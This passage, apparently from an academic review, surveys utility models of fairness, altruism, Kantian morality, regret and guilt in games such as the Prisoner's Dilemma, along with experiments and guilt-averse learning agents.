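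If both players expect cooperation, and each believes the other expects it, Row's utility is 3 + 1/2 · 3/2 = 3.75 from cooperating and 5 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 5.25 from defecting, so Row defects. But the kindness terms do not grow with the stakes. If a point is worth only 0.2, Row's utility is 1.35 from cooperating and 1.25 from defecting, and mutual cooperation becomes what Rabin called a fairness equilibrium. The cut-off is 1/4 per point. Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes, because each player responds to unkindness in kind. By contrast, multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change the choices of an altruist or an inequity-averse player.

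If a rule forced Column to cooperate, Column's kindness would be zero and Row would defect at any stakes, even though the points in every cell Row can reach would be unchanged. The die example works the same way. A responder who thinks the proposer expected acceptance assigns a kindness of −1/2 to the chosen offer of 2, because the proposer could have offered 5. At low stakes the responder rejects it, giving up a little money to hurt someone who was unkind. The die's offer is neither kind nor unkind, so the responder takes the money.

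Levine instead made the weight depend on what kind of person the other player is. Each player has an altruism coefficient a, and the weight on the other's payoff is

w = (a_own + λ · a_other) / (1 + λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the other's character matters. Take a player with a = 0.5 and λ = 1 in the 5-3-1-0 game. With a partner whose coefficient is 0.9, its weight is 0.7, and it cooperates whatever the partner does. With a partner like itself the weight is 0.5, and its best replies are those of Chicken. With a spiteful partner at −0.5 the weight is 0, and it always defects.

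In Levine's model, an offer matters as evidence of the proposer's altruism or spite. A responder with a = 0 and λ = 1 who infers from the chosen 8-to-2 split that the proposer's coefficient is −0.6 puts a weight of −0.3 on the proposer's payoff. Accepting is then worth 2 − 0.3 · 8 = −0.4, so the responder rejects. The die's offer reveals nothing about the proposer, so a responder who thinks the average proposer is neither altruistic nor spiteful accepts it. If the responder already knew from elsewhere that the proposer was spiteful, Levine's responder might reject even the die's offer, while Rabin's would still accept it.

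Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez (2010), cited by Capraro and colleagues, found that responders reject the same offer at different rates depending on which other offers the proposer could have made. A utility function that depends only on the final division of money cannot explain this difference.

### What if everyone did the same?

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) proposed a player that gives no weight to the other's payoff at all. Their *homo moralis* asks partly what its action will earn, and partly what the action would earn if the other player took it too. Write π(a, b) for the material payoff from playing a against b. The utility of playing a is then

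U = (1 − κ) · π(a, b) + κ · π(a, a)

The degree of morality κ runs from 0 (selfishness) to 1 (a version of Kant's rule that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal law).

In the 5-3-1-0 game, the agent puts weight 1 − κ on its actual payoff and κ on the payoff it would get if both players chose its action. Against a sure cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, so cooperating is a best reply when κ ≥ 1/2. Against a sure defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is a best reply when κ ≥ 1/3. The game is Chicken when κ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and cooperation dominates when κ is above 1/2. The general thresholds are (T − R)/(T − P) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(R − S) against a defector.

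In the donation game, where a player pays c to give the other b, both thresholds equal c/b, as they do for altruism. Cooperation in that game therefore cannot show whether a player cares about the other player or about the rule, but other games can separate the two motives. In the earlier game where matching on A pays 2 each and matching on B pays 1, altruism gave neither player a reason to pick A. A *homo moralis* with κ above 1/2 picks A whatever it expects the other to do, because A is the better choice for both to make. Altruism better explains giving in the dictator game. If a coin decides who divides the money and both people follow the same plan, giving part of it away earns each the same on average as keeping everything. A *homo moralis* with κ below 1 therefore gives nothing, unless it dislikes risk and values sharing as insurance. Yet in an analysis that Capraro and colleagues cite,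 of more than 3,500 dictators who had correctly identified the choice that paid them most, the average gift was 30.8 per cent.

Jon Elster has called this kind of Kantian reasoning magical thinking, because the player acts as though its choice could bring about the other's. Alger and Weibull answer with an evolutionary model in which selection favours a κ equal to an index of how strongly similar players tend to be matched with each other. If partners resemble each other more often than they would by chance, a player's choice is some evidence about its partner's. The favoured κ is 0 when partners meet at random.

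With κ = 1 for everyone, the result is a Kantian equilibrium, in which no player would prefer that everyone change their action in the same way. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual cooperation. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) examined whether designers could build artificial agents to play this way, because such agents will deal with people who often reason morally, and reached a mostly discouraging answer.

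One difficulty is that identical behaviour can be bad for everybody. In a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter, 20 agents may each submit their name, and an agent wins a prize only if no other agent submits one. The best common strategy is to submit with probability 1/20, which gives each agent about a 1.9 per cent chance of winning and leaves the prize unclaimed in more than 60 per cent of cases. Agents that communicate can do better if each draws a random number and the remainder when the sum is divided by 20 determines the winner. This gives each agent a 5 per cent chance and always awards the prize. Another difficulty is that several actions may be equally good if everyone takes the same one. Three agents that choose at random among four such actions can end up with a sixteenth of what they would get by matching.

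Finding the best common randomised strategy can also be computationally impractical. Istrate proved it NP-hard even in two-player symmetric games, because an algorithm for it could also find the largest fully connected group in any network. He suggests narrower goals for agents, such as maximising the sum of expected payoffs or the expected payoff of the worst-off player, which linear programming can do efficiently. He also describes agents with bounded greed, which abandon the Kantian action only if doing so yields more than λ times the payoff. In the 5-3-1-0 game, exploiting a cooperator yields 5/3 of the payoff from cooperating, so an agent with λ above 5/3 will still cooperate.

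### Six utility functions and 96 students

The models make different predictions about the same choices, so an experiment can compare them. In *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020), 96 students in Zürich played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before replying. Each player earned 30 points for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 5. Ten points were worth 3 Swiss francs. Every student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move. Each then estimated how often others would cooperate in reply, and earned more for an accurate estimate. Afterwards, a die roll determined who was the first player and who was the second.

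As second movers, 45 students always defected, 36 copied the first mover, 9 always cooperated and 6 did the opposite of the first mover.

The 36 students who copied the other player's move are hard to explain with a fixed altruism weight. In this game, an altruist returns cooperation only if its weight is at least 4/5, but any weight above 1/8 makes it cooperate with a defector, so an altruist who returns cooperation would also cooperate with defectors. Inequity aversion can explain these students, since β ≥ 4/9 makes them return cooperation and no α makes them cooperate with a defector.

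Miettinen and colleagues counted a model as explaining a student's choices if some parameter values made all three choices optimal, given the student's stated beliefs. They required the same parameter values for all students who made the same three choices. The "conditional welfare" model is Charness and Rabin's function with no negative weights, and the "reciprocity" model adds a third parameter that lowers the concern for a first mover who defected.

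| Model | Students explained | Score after correction for permissiveness | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 28% | 0.16 | 316 |
| Fixed altruism weight | 44% | 0.02 | 323 |
| Inequity aversion | 60% | 0.28 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 82% | 0.26 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 | 218 |
| *Homo moralis* | 83% | 0.33 | 289 |

The raw percentages favour permissive models. A model in which everyone is indifferent between all options would explain 100 per cent of students but predict nothing. The third column therefore takes the share of students a model explains and subtracts the share of possible answers it allows, with students sorted by their replies into four groups instead of eight. *Homo moralis* ranks first on this score. The last column comes from a statistical fit that lets students make random errors and penalises extra parameters. There, conditional welfare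 ranks first and *homo moralis* fourth. When all 96 students had to share one set of parameters, inequity aversion did best, while altruism and *homo moralis* did no better than selfishness. The best model therefore depends on the measure, but a fixed altruism weight does badly on all of them.

In the table, the reciprocity model explained 80 students and conditional welfare explained 79. This small difference is weak evidence that intentions hardly matter, because the game does little to distinguish the two models. A second mover who cooperates with a defector ends up far behind, so a player who cares about rank and a player who cares about conduct give the same reply. There were too few data to test Levine's model. Each student played only once, and the analysis assumes that none of them minded risk.

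Of the students who copied the first mover, 92 per cent cooperated when they moved first themselves, against 29 per cent of those who always defected. Inequity aversion with accurate beliefs predicts the opposite, because a student who minds inequality should dread being exploited and so be less willing than a selfish student to cooperate first. Much of the gap came from the students' beliefs about others. Those who copied expected others to return cooperation 67 per cent of the time, and those who always defected expected 35 per cent, when the true figure was 47. People seem to assume that others are like them, and if a model of preferences leaves out this bias, it will attribute cooperation to kindness when the cause is optimism. Even with the students' own beliefs included, inequity aversion explained the first moves of only 21 of the 36 who copied.

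Other tests look at features that whole families of models share. The standard outcome-based models imply that someone ranking points along a straight line of possible divisions will have one favourite and like the others less the further they lie from it. Levati, Nicholas and Rai (2011), in *Testing the Framework of Other-Regarding Preferences*, asked 480 students in Jena to rank five divisions of money, in variants of the dictator game and of a game in which a first mover trusts the divider. Depending on the variant, between 54 and 79 per cent of the rankings fitted this pattern, far more than the 13 per cent expected from random ranking. But the rankings of students who departed from self-interest, whom the models were designed to describe, fitted it less often than those of selfish students. One ranking that breaks the pattern puts giving 10 out of 20 first, giving nothing second and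 giving 5 last. Perhaps such a person wants to be fair but sees no point in being only partly fair.

### When only the words change

All of these functions, apart from Rabin's and Levine's, take as input only the amounts of money that each combination of actions would pay. Capraro and colleagues note that this includes *homo moralis* if π stands for money. They call such preferences outcome-based and argue that no such function can describe how people behave, because people choose differently when the description of the game changes but the amounts do not.

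How much people give also depends on which options they have. John List (2007) gave dictators $10 and recipients $5, and let the dictators pass on up to $5. About 70 per cent gave something, most commonly $2.50. When List also allowed them to take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20 per cent took the dollar. So the option to take changed some people's preference from giving to keeping, even though they did not use it. Other dictators share when they have to play, but will pay $1 to avoid the game.

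The rest of the evidence concerns how the wording of a game affects people's choices. Cooperation rates in a Prisoner's Dilemma differ depending on whether it is called the "community game" or the "Wall Street game", and on whether the moves are labelled "I cooperate" and "I cheat" or A and B. Responders turn down an ultimatum offer more often when the button is labelled as rejecting the offer than when it is labelled as reducing the proposer's payoff. When one person chooses between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total, they choose an option more often if it has a label such as "more fair" or "more generous".

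One way to model this is to add a term for how right an action seems. Suppose Row gets a moral bonus of m points for cooperating in the 5-3-1-0 game. Row then cooperates with a defector if m is at least 1 and with a cooperator if m is at least 2. If m is 0.5 when the moves are labelled A and B, and 2.5 when defecting is labelled cheating, changing the labels switches Row from always defecting to always cooperating.

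Language-based preferences go further and attach utility to descriptions of a situation, which may include what the players believe. Capraro and colleagues give an example with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs in which neither player wants to live up to low expectations. Alice loses 6 points if she defects when Bob was sure that she would, so she cooperates if he is sure and defects otherwise. Either way, Bob's expectation doesn't match what she does. Nash equilibrium requires correct expectations, so this game has none, even in randomised strategies.

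A defender of outcome-based preferences can reply that the words change what players expect of each other without changing their preferences. An inequity-averse player with α = β = 0.6 cooperates if it is 85 per cent confident that its partner will cooperate and defects if it is 70 per cent confident, and a name like "community game" could easily raise its confidence by that much. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) gave roughly this explanation, assuming that the name changes beliefs about how altruistic the other player is. A related explanation is based on *Homo moralis*. If people in markets deal with strangers and people in communities deal with others like themselves, the two words may evoke different degrees of morality.

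In some experiments, dictators were more generous when the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take it, but several other experiments did not find this effect.

The argument from beliefs works well for the Prisoner's Dilemma but badly for the dictator game, where the recipient makes no move for the dictator to predict. A dictator might still care what the recipient or an onlooker thinks, but a defender who makes this reply concedes that utility depends on more than money.

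A better objection is that a theory with a free utility for every description can fit anything, as can the model on which everyone is indifferent. It makes predictions only if researchers measure the moral term separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) did this by asking people how socially appropriate each option was and paying them for matching the most common answer. People rated keeping everything as far less inappropriate when the dictator could also have taken money, which fits List's finding that dictators gave less when they had that option.

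## Regret and guilt as terms in a utility function

A modeller can subtract either regret or guilt from a player's material payoff. Regret compares that payoff with what another choice would have earned the player. Guilt, as economists model it, compares the other player's payoff with what that player expected to get. Of the two, only guilt can make a player cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Regret in algorithms and in people

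In learning theory, algorithmic regret is the total score that the best single action would have earned over all rounds, given the other side's moves, minus the learner's actual score. It involves no feeling. A learner that cooperates for 100 rounds of the 5-3-1-0 game with a partner who also cooperates scores 300. Defecting against those same moves would have scored 500, so the learner's algorithmic regret is 200, and an algorithm that reduces this number learns to defect. The calculation treats the partner's moves as fixed. If the partner was playing tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, defecting throughout would have earned 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104.

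In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed that people choosing between risky options anticipate the regret they might feel on learning what the other option would have paid, and choose partly to avoid it. *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023) describes a Dutch lottery that uses this anticipated regret. The ticket number is the player's postcode, so people who did not buy a ticket find out from their neighbours that they would have won.

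Blame is a judgement about who is responsible. In these models, blaming the other player can relieve a player's own regret, and the prospect of being blamed can deter a player from doing harm.

### Defection leaves nothing to regret

The simplest utility function with regret is

U = x_own − r · (x_best − x_own)

where x_best is the most the player could have earned against the move the other player made, and r is the strength of regret. The table applies it to the 5-3-1-0 game.

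| Outcome | Row's points | Best available to Row | Row's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Row defects | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Row never regrets defecting, because defection is the best reply to both of Column's moves. Cooperating is worth 3 − 2r if Column cooperates and −r if Column defects, so a stronger dislike of regret (a larger r) makes cooperating less attractive. The same holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma, and for any regret term that grows with the payoff missed. After mutual defection, Row may well wish that both had cooperated, but Row could not have brought that about alone.

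This regret term does not change behaviour in other games either. The formula rearranges to (1 + r) · x_own − r · x_best, and x_best depends only on Column's move. Row therefore ranks its own moves the same way with or without the regret term, whatever it believes about Column. Vravosinos proves that the equilibria, including those in which players randomise, stay the same in any game where both players move once and at the same time.

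Regret starts to matter when large regrets weigh more than proportionately, as they do in Loomes and Sugden's theory. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a hunter who goes for the stag alone misses 1 point, and a hunter who takes a hare while the partner waits for the stag misses 2. If the regret term is the square of the missed payoff and r = 1, regret lowers their utilities by a further 1 and 4. Hunting stag is then the better choice if the probability that the partner does so is above 1/4, compared with 1/3 without regret.

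### The traveller's dilemma

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2012) changed the decision rule instead of the utility function. Their best-known application is the traveller's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. In the version Vravosinos uses, two players each name a whole number of dollars from 11 to 20. Both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty of the same size. With a bonus of $2, the best reply to 20 is 19, which pays $21. The best reply to 19 is 18, and this reasoning continues down to 11, the only equilibrium. In experiments, people, including game theorists, name much higher numbers, though the numbers fall as the bonus rises.

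Players who follow Halpern and Pass's rule, iterated regret minimisation, don't assign probabilities to each other's choices. They work out the greatest regret each number could cause, keep the numbers for which it is smallest, and repeat the process with only those. Naming 11 could cause a regret of $8, because if the other player names 20, naming 19 would have paid $21 instead of $13. The greatest regret for any number from 16 to 20 is $3. Among those five, 17 has a greatest regret of $2 and the others still have $3, so both players name 17. Raising the bonus from $2 to $3 lowers the answer to 15, and in experiments choices also fall as the bonus rises.

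In the Prisoner's Dilemma the same rule selects defection immediately, because its greatest regret is 0 and that of cooperation is 2.

### Dividing regret from blame

Vravosinos keeps ordinary best replies but argues that people regret less when someone else is partly responsible. In his model

U = x_own − r · max(x_best − [d · x_blame + (1 − d) · x_own], 0)

Here x_blame is what the player would have received if the other had made the selfish best reply to the player's move. If this is not higher than what the player actually got, x_own replaces it. The number d, from 0 to 1, is the player's tendency to blame. Using the selfish reply as the baseline is a cautious assumption, since players never blame each other for refusing to make a sacrifice.

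In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who waits for the stag alone can blame the partner, who would also have done better by hunting it. If d is at least 0.2, this blame removes all the hunter's regret. A hunter who takes a hare while the partner waits for the stag has nobody to blame and feels the full regret of 2. With r = 1, hunting stag is then the better choice when the probability that the partner hunts stag too exceeds 1/5, instead of 1/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, blame doesn't reduce Row's regret from cooperating, because a partner who defected made a selfish best reply and a partner who cooperated did Row a favour. The regret stays at 1 or 2.

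To test the model, Vravosinos asked 202 people at New York University to imagine outcomes in pairs of small games. In one game of each pair, the other player had passed up a best reply that would have helped both. The participants rated their regret and blame on seven-point scales, and their answers supported the idea that blame relieves regret. They also played the traveller's dilemma for money, with numbers from 80 to 200, and 100 of them played a Stag Hunt. Those who blamed more and regretted less in the survey named higher numbers and chose stag more often. A third trait, such as a general readiness to expect cooperation, could explain this correlation. The model may also explain an earlier finding by Bolton and colleagues (2016) that people choose stag more readily when a person chooses the other player's move than when a computer picks it at random, since one cannot blame a random draw.

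In the traveller's dilemma, the model adds equilibria in which players randomise over higher numbers, and these disappear once the bonus is large enough. With r = 1 and d = 0.5, there are 67 equilibria at a bonus of $2, while at $3 the only equilibrium is for both players to name 11. The model gets the direction of the bonus's effect right, but it rules out little behaviour when it has 67 equilibria.

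### Guilt as a shortfall from expectations

The usual formula for guilt dates from 2007, when Battigalli and Dufwenberg, in *Guilt in Games*, defined letting someone down as giving them less money than they expected before play began. In a two-player game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilt-averse player has the utility

U = x_own − θ · max(x_expected − x_other, 0)

where x_expected is what the player thinks the other expected to get and θ is the player's sensitivity to guilt. If part of a shortfall would have happened whatever the player did, that part does not count. Some papers use "guilt" for the β of inequity aversion, but β penalises being ahead regardless of what anyone expected.

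If Column cooperates and thinks Row will cooperate with probability q, Column expects 3q points but gets 0 if Row defects. Defecting therefore gains Row 2 points but lowers its utility by 3θq through guilt, so Row cooperates when θq is at least 2/3. With θ = 1, this requires q to be at least 2/3. Row always defects if θ is below 2/3, because q cannot exceed 1.

If Column defects, it gets 5 points when Row cooperates and 1 when Row defects, so it expects 1 + 4q on average. If Row also defects, Column gets 4q less than it expected. Row can prevent this shortfall by cooperating, which means giving up 1 point, so with θ = 1 it cooperates with a defector when q is at least 1/4. The table shows Row's utility at three values of q.

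| Outcome, θ = 1 | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Row defects | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Row's best replies | Always defect | As in Chicken | Always cooperate |

An ordinary payoff matrix cannot represent these preferences. It assigns each player one utility for each combination of moves, but exploiting a cooperator is worth 5, 3.5 or 2 to the same Row, depending on what Row thinks Column expected. A modeller also cannot treat q as an extra move, because nobody chooses it. John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1989) developed psychological games, in which utility depends on beliefs as well as moves, for such cases. In equilibrium, players give best replies and hold correct beliefs about moves and about each other's beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that every game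 with their guilt term has an equilibrium, unlike the earlier example in which neither player wanted to live up to low expectations.

In equilibrium, beliefs are correct, which rules out some values of q. If both players defect for certain, each expects 1 point and gets it, so neither feels guilty and mutual defection is an equilibrium for any θ. More generally, Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that when players move simultaneously and nothing depends on chance, guilt never removes an equilibrium in which players do not randomise, though it can add others. Jensen and Kozlovskaya (2016), in *A Representation Theorem for Guilt Aversion*, show that in the Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if both players have θ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), and one-sided cooperation is an equilibrium if the cooperator has θ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P). In the 5-3-1-0 game these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4, the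 same as those for the altruism weight w. But an altruist above the threshold cooperates whatever the partner expects, while a guilt-averse player with θ = 1 can end up in any of the four cells.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model a player who minds being blamed more than causing harm. In one example, Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal it. A lone thief gets $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Cleo sees only that her money is gone. If guilt sensitivity θ is between 1 and 2, plain guilt can keep both of them honest, because a lone thief's guilt of 2θ outweighs the $2 gain. Fear of blame cannot keep both honest, because Cleo must divide her suspicion between them. At least one of them would bear no more than half the blame, which reduces that person's utility by at most θ, less than the $2 gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the victim knows who did it, the two kinds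 of guilt lead to the same non-random equilibria.

Guilt can also make a player too careful with other people's money. In another example, Ann, who gains nothing either way, chooses for Bob between a certain $5 and an even chance of $0 or $12. If Bob expects her to choose the gamble, he expects $6 on average. The gamble would leave him an average of $3 short of that, since half the time he would get nothing, while the safe option would leave him $1 short. Ann therefore takes the safe option however small her θ, although the gamble pays Bob more on average.

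### A theory that fits too much

Jensen and Kozlovskaya object that the linear guilt term can explain almost any behaviour. In the dictator game, a dictator with θ below 1 gives nothing, and one with θ of at least 1 gives exactly what the recipient expects, so every possible gift is an equilibrium. Real gifts show more of a pattern. In a survey of 129 dictator experiments that they cite, people gave 28 per cent on average, and fewer than one in ten gave more than 60 per cent.

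Under the linear term, people will pay the same amount to avoid a unit of guilt however rich they are. Jensen and Kozlovskaya suggest replacing x_own with its logarithm, so that this amount rises in proportion to income. A dictator with $10 and θ = 0.2 then gives what the recipient expects, up to $5. This fits an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010), in which gifts did not always match the dictators' beliefs about what recipients expected.

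In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the linear model requires less guilt for cooperating with a defector than for cooperating with a cooperator. Experiments suggest the opposite. In one face-to-face study that Jensen and Kozlovskaya cite, 90 per cent of cooperators switched to defection when they thought the other player would defect. In the logarithmic model, mutual cooperation in the 5-3-1-0 game needs θ of about 0.17, and one-sided cooperation is never an equilibrium because the cooperator's payoff is 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. If every payoff is 1 point higher, the thresholds are about 0.14 for mutual cooperation and 0.17 for one-sided cooperation, so their order still fits the evidence but the gap almost disappears.

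### Learning agents with guilt

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built an early learning agent with this kind of guilt. "Theory of mind" means the ability to represent what others think. The agent estimates the probability that its partner will cooperate and the probability q that the partner assigns to the agent's own cooperation. After each episode, it updates both estimates, combines them into the payoff φ that the partner presumably expected, and subtracts θ · max(φ − partner's payoff, 0) from its own reward.

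Nguyen and colleagues tested the agent on Stag Hunts. With the payoffs used earlier, guilt makes hunting stag the best reply even to a hare hunter if θ is above 1/(φ − 1), for φ between 1 and 3. If the partner expected 2 points, for example, θ must be above 1. They conclude that guilt can remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. But it can move a pair of learners towards the stag only while φ stays above 1. If two agents have settled on hares and expect nothing better, φ is 1 and their guilt term is zero, in line with Battigalli and Dufwenberg's proof.

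θ was 200 in a test where the payoffs were 40 for a shared stag, 20 each for two hare hunters, 30 for a lone hare hunter and 0 for the partner left waiting. With θ that high, guilt takes effect as soon as the partner expects more than 20.1. After 500 rounds, agents that updated their estimate of the partner's expectations cooperated more than guilt-averse agents that did not, especially when both started out unlikely to cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues also trained agents to hunt on a small grid. Selfish agents that started near the hares learned to hunt hares. Inequity-averse agents learned to hunt the stag, and guilt-averse agents learned to do so faster. After each episode, the agents were told whether their partner's behaviour had counted as cooperative, which may not be clear with a real partner. And since mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium for selfish players in a Stag Hunt,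 these results do not show that guilt would produce it in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the guilt weight θ from human data. They used records of 40 people in a brain scanner who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves and a partner. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few trials. Mehta and Shah estimated how much a partner's bad outcome lowered the participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice and when the partner had, and set θ to the difference, 1.118.

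Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on a similar task, in which the agents took turns choosing between a safe option and a lottery for both of them over 20 rounds. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner's result fell below the lottery's average, the agent's reward was reduced by the shortfall times a weight. With weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.118, the agents chose the safe option in 10, 15, 40 and 46 per cent of rounds. People choosing for two had chosen it in 48 per cent. Mehta and Shah conclude that designers can set the size of a social penalty better by using data from people than by guessing.

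The evidence for this is thin. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the true weight could be large and positive, large and negative, or zero. The paper describes the method as neurally grounded, but Mehta and Shah used the happiness ratings, not the brain images. The weight also has the wrong units, since it is in happiness points per bad outcome but multiplies an amount of money. Safe choices rose steadily with the weight, so some weight a little above 1 was bound to match the human rate, and with one training run per weight it is hard to say which. People may also have chosen the safe payment because they disliked risk to themselves, which the agents' reward leaves out. The lottery is also not a social dilemma, and the agents learned something like Ann's caution on Bob's behalf.

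### When guilt can survive

A player who punishes itself for defecting loses payoff that others keep, so such players might die out. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, study this in a population that plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and whose members tend to imitate successful players. A guilt-prone player starts by defecting, loses γ from its payoff as a result, and may then switch to cooperation. Players with non-social guilt feel it whatever the partner feels. Players with social guilt feel it only if the partner does too, and they lose a further γ_s for finding out. Neither kind of guilt depends on expectations. The population also contains unemotional cooperators, unemotional defectors, and defectors who feel guilt but never switch to cooperation.

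Reformers with non-social guilt always lose to unemotional defectors, who exploit them from the second round on. Reformers with social guilt keep defecting against such partners. Over n rounds they have the advantage over both unemotional defectors and the guilty who never reform when

(n − 1)γ − γ_s > (n − 1)(T − R + P − S)/2

γ + (n + 1)γ_s < (n − 1)(R − P)

The first condition requires guilt to reduce utility enough that an agent does not gain by defecting and then feeling guilty. The second requires the total utility lost to be smaller than the gains from cooperating. In ten rounds of the 5-3-1-0 game, γ must lie between 1.5 and 18 if reading the partner takes away no utility (γ_s = 0), and between about 1.6 and 7 if γ_s is 1. When γ_s is above about 1.5, no value of γ meets both conditions.

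Even within these limits, non-social reformers can displace social ones because they avoid the cost of watching their partners. Unemotional defectors then displace the non-social reformers, and social guilt can return. In simulations where any of 100 players could meet any other, non-social guilt never became established, and social guilt was most common when γ was close to the cost of cooperating. At higher values of γ, unemotional cooperators tended to replace guilt-prone players, and defectors exploited those cooperators.

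Networks changed this result. When each of 900 players on a grid met only its four neighbours, and reading a partner reduced a player's payoff little or not at all, social guilt dominated over a wide range of γ. On networks where a few players had very many contacts, non-social guilt also became common if cooperation brought large enough benefits, because guilt-prone players formed clusters that defectors could not easily exploit. The model leaves out accidental defection, one of the main situations in which guilt might be useful.

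O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, considers two players who return defection for defection and can get stuck in retaliation after a single mistake. An apology can end the retaliation, but if apologies are free, a cheat can apologise and defect again. Apology can therefore evolve only if it is costly, hard to fake, or both. In the 5-3-1-0 game, a sincere player whose apology restores cooperation gains 2 points in each remaining round. A cheat who defects right after apologising gains 4 points, then loses the partner's trust again. With ten rounds left, an apology that costs between 4 and 20 points is worth making only if the player is sincere. O'Connor thinks this may help explain why guilt leads people to costly acts such as reparation and self-punishment. Guilt has no typical facial expression, so others cannot simply see it, but if expressions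 of guilt are even slightly trustworthy, the apology need not cost as much.

### Emotions on display

Computer characters can display regret without feeling it or giving anything up, and the displays still affect people. Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion*, analysed data from 319 people who each played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma online. The payoffs were those of the 5-3-1-0 game with 2 points added to every cell. Participants believed they were playing another person, but the partner was a program with an animated face. Half the participants faced a generous strategy, which always cooperated after mutual cooperation and sometimes cooperated after the participant had defected. The other half faced an extortionist strategy, which started by defecting and never cooperated after the participant had defected.

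The faces followed one of two patterns. Cooperative faces showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. Competitive faces showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploiting the participant. Only the competitive pattern shows regret over a missed payoff. A player who has just exploited a cooperator could not have earned more, so the regret on the cooperative faces is closer to guilt.

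An earlier analysis of the same experiment by Celso de Melo and Kazunori Terada (2020) found that people cooperated more with generous partners than with extortionists, and more when the partner's face was cooperative, though the face made no difference with extortionists. One explanation is that people infer a partner's goal from their expression. A partner who looks pleased after mutual cooperation probably wants more of it, so the expression changes what people expect, but not necessarily what they feel.

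Angelika-Nikita and colleagues found that a partner's facial expressions also affect how players feel. After every round, participants reported how they felt about the result. Those who saw cooperative faces took relatively more joy in mutual cooperation, and those who saw competitive faces took more in exploiting the partner. The faces affected these reports more than the partner's strategy did. In most conditions, participants rarely reported joy in the round after the partner had smiled, so they were not simply catching the partner's mood. Their feelings were only weakly related to their next move, which depended more on what had just happened in the game.

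People who played extortionists with cooperative faces ignored the faces when choosing their moves, but still reported relatively more joy in cooperating than in exploiting. Participants knew that their partner would see the feelings they reported, so some may have adjusted their answers to suit the partner. The analysis also treats 6,380 rounds as independent although each person contributed 20, which probably makes the effects look more certain than they are.

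## Ambivalence and commitment, and whether one utility number can hold them

Once a modeller has subtracted guilt or regret from a player's payoff, the player picks the option with the highest total, and the matter is closed. Several philosophers and economists think this leaves something out. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to reach a dying relative has chosen rightly, but may still apologise and feel that they owe the friend something. Such a person is ambivalent, meaning that the reasons on both sides stay in force after the choice. (Schelling used the word for something else, a player's relation to a partner who is also a rival.)

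The criticism of utility functions can be set out in steps:

1. A utility function gives every outcome one number, so for any two outcomes it either ranks one higher or ranks them equal.
2. Ranking the options does not use up an ambivalent agent's reasons. The reasons for the rejected option remain.
3. The remaining reasons affect what the agent does later, for example by leading it to apologise or make amends.
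4. Anyone who wants to predict the agent or deal with it needs to know what it will do later.

It follows that a utility function omits something that matters.

### Must an agent rank everything?

The first premise is a standard requirement. According to Morris and Ripstein's *Practical Reason and Preference*, the traditional theory of rational choice requires a complete and transitive ranking of ends. Completeness makes all alternatives comparable, and transitivity ensures that at least one ranks no lower than any other.

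One might defend completeness by arguing that an agent has to act. Ainslie (2021), in *Elster's Eclecticism in Analyzing Emotion*, argues that competing options must be valued in the same neural currency, or in currencies that convert into each other, because the brain must be able to weigh any behaviour against any alternative. For example, when he chooses between the stairs and a lift, he imagines the stairs, then the faster but less predictable lift, and then the stairs again if the choice is close.

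People clearly weigh unlike things, but they may not end up ranking them. Someone torn between two jobs, for example, may choose by tossing a coin or taking the one with the earlier deadline. Ainslie also grants that what researchers know about this mechanism does not come from work on emotions specifically.

### Reasons that outlast the choice

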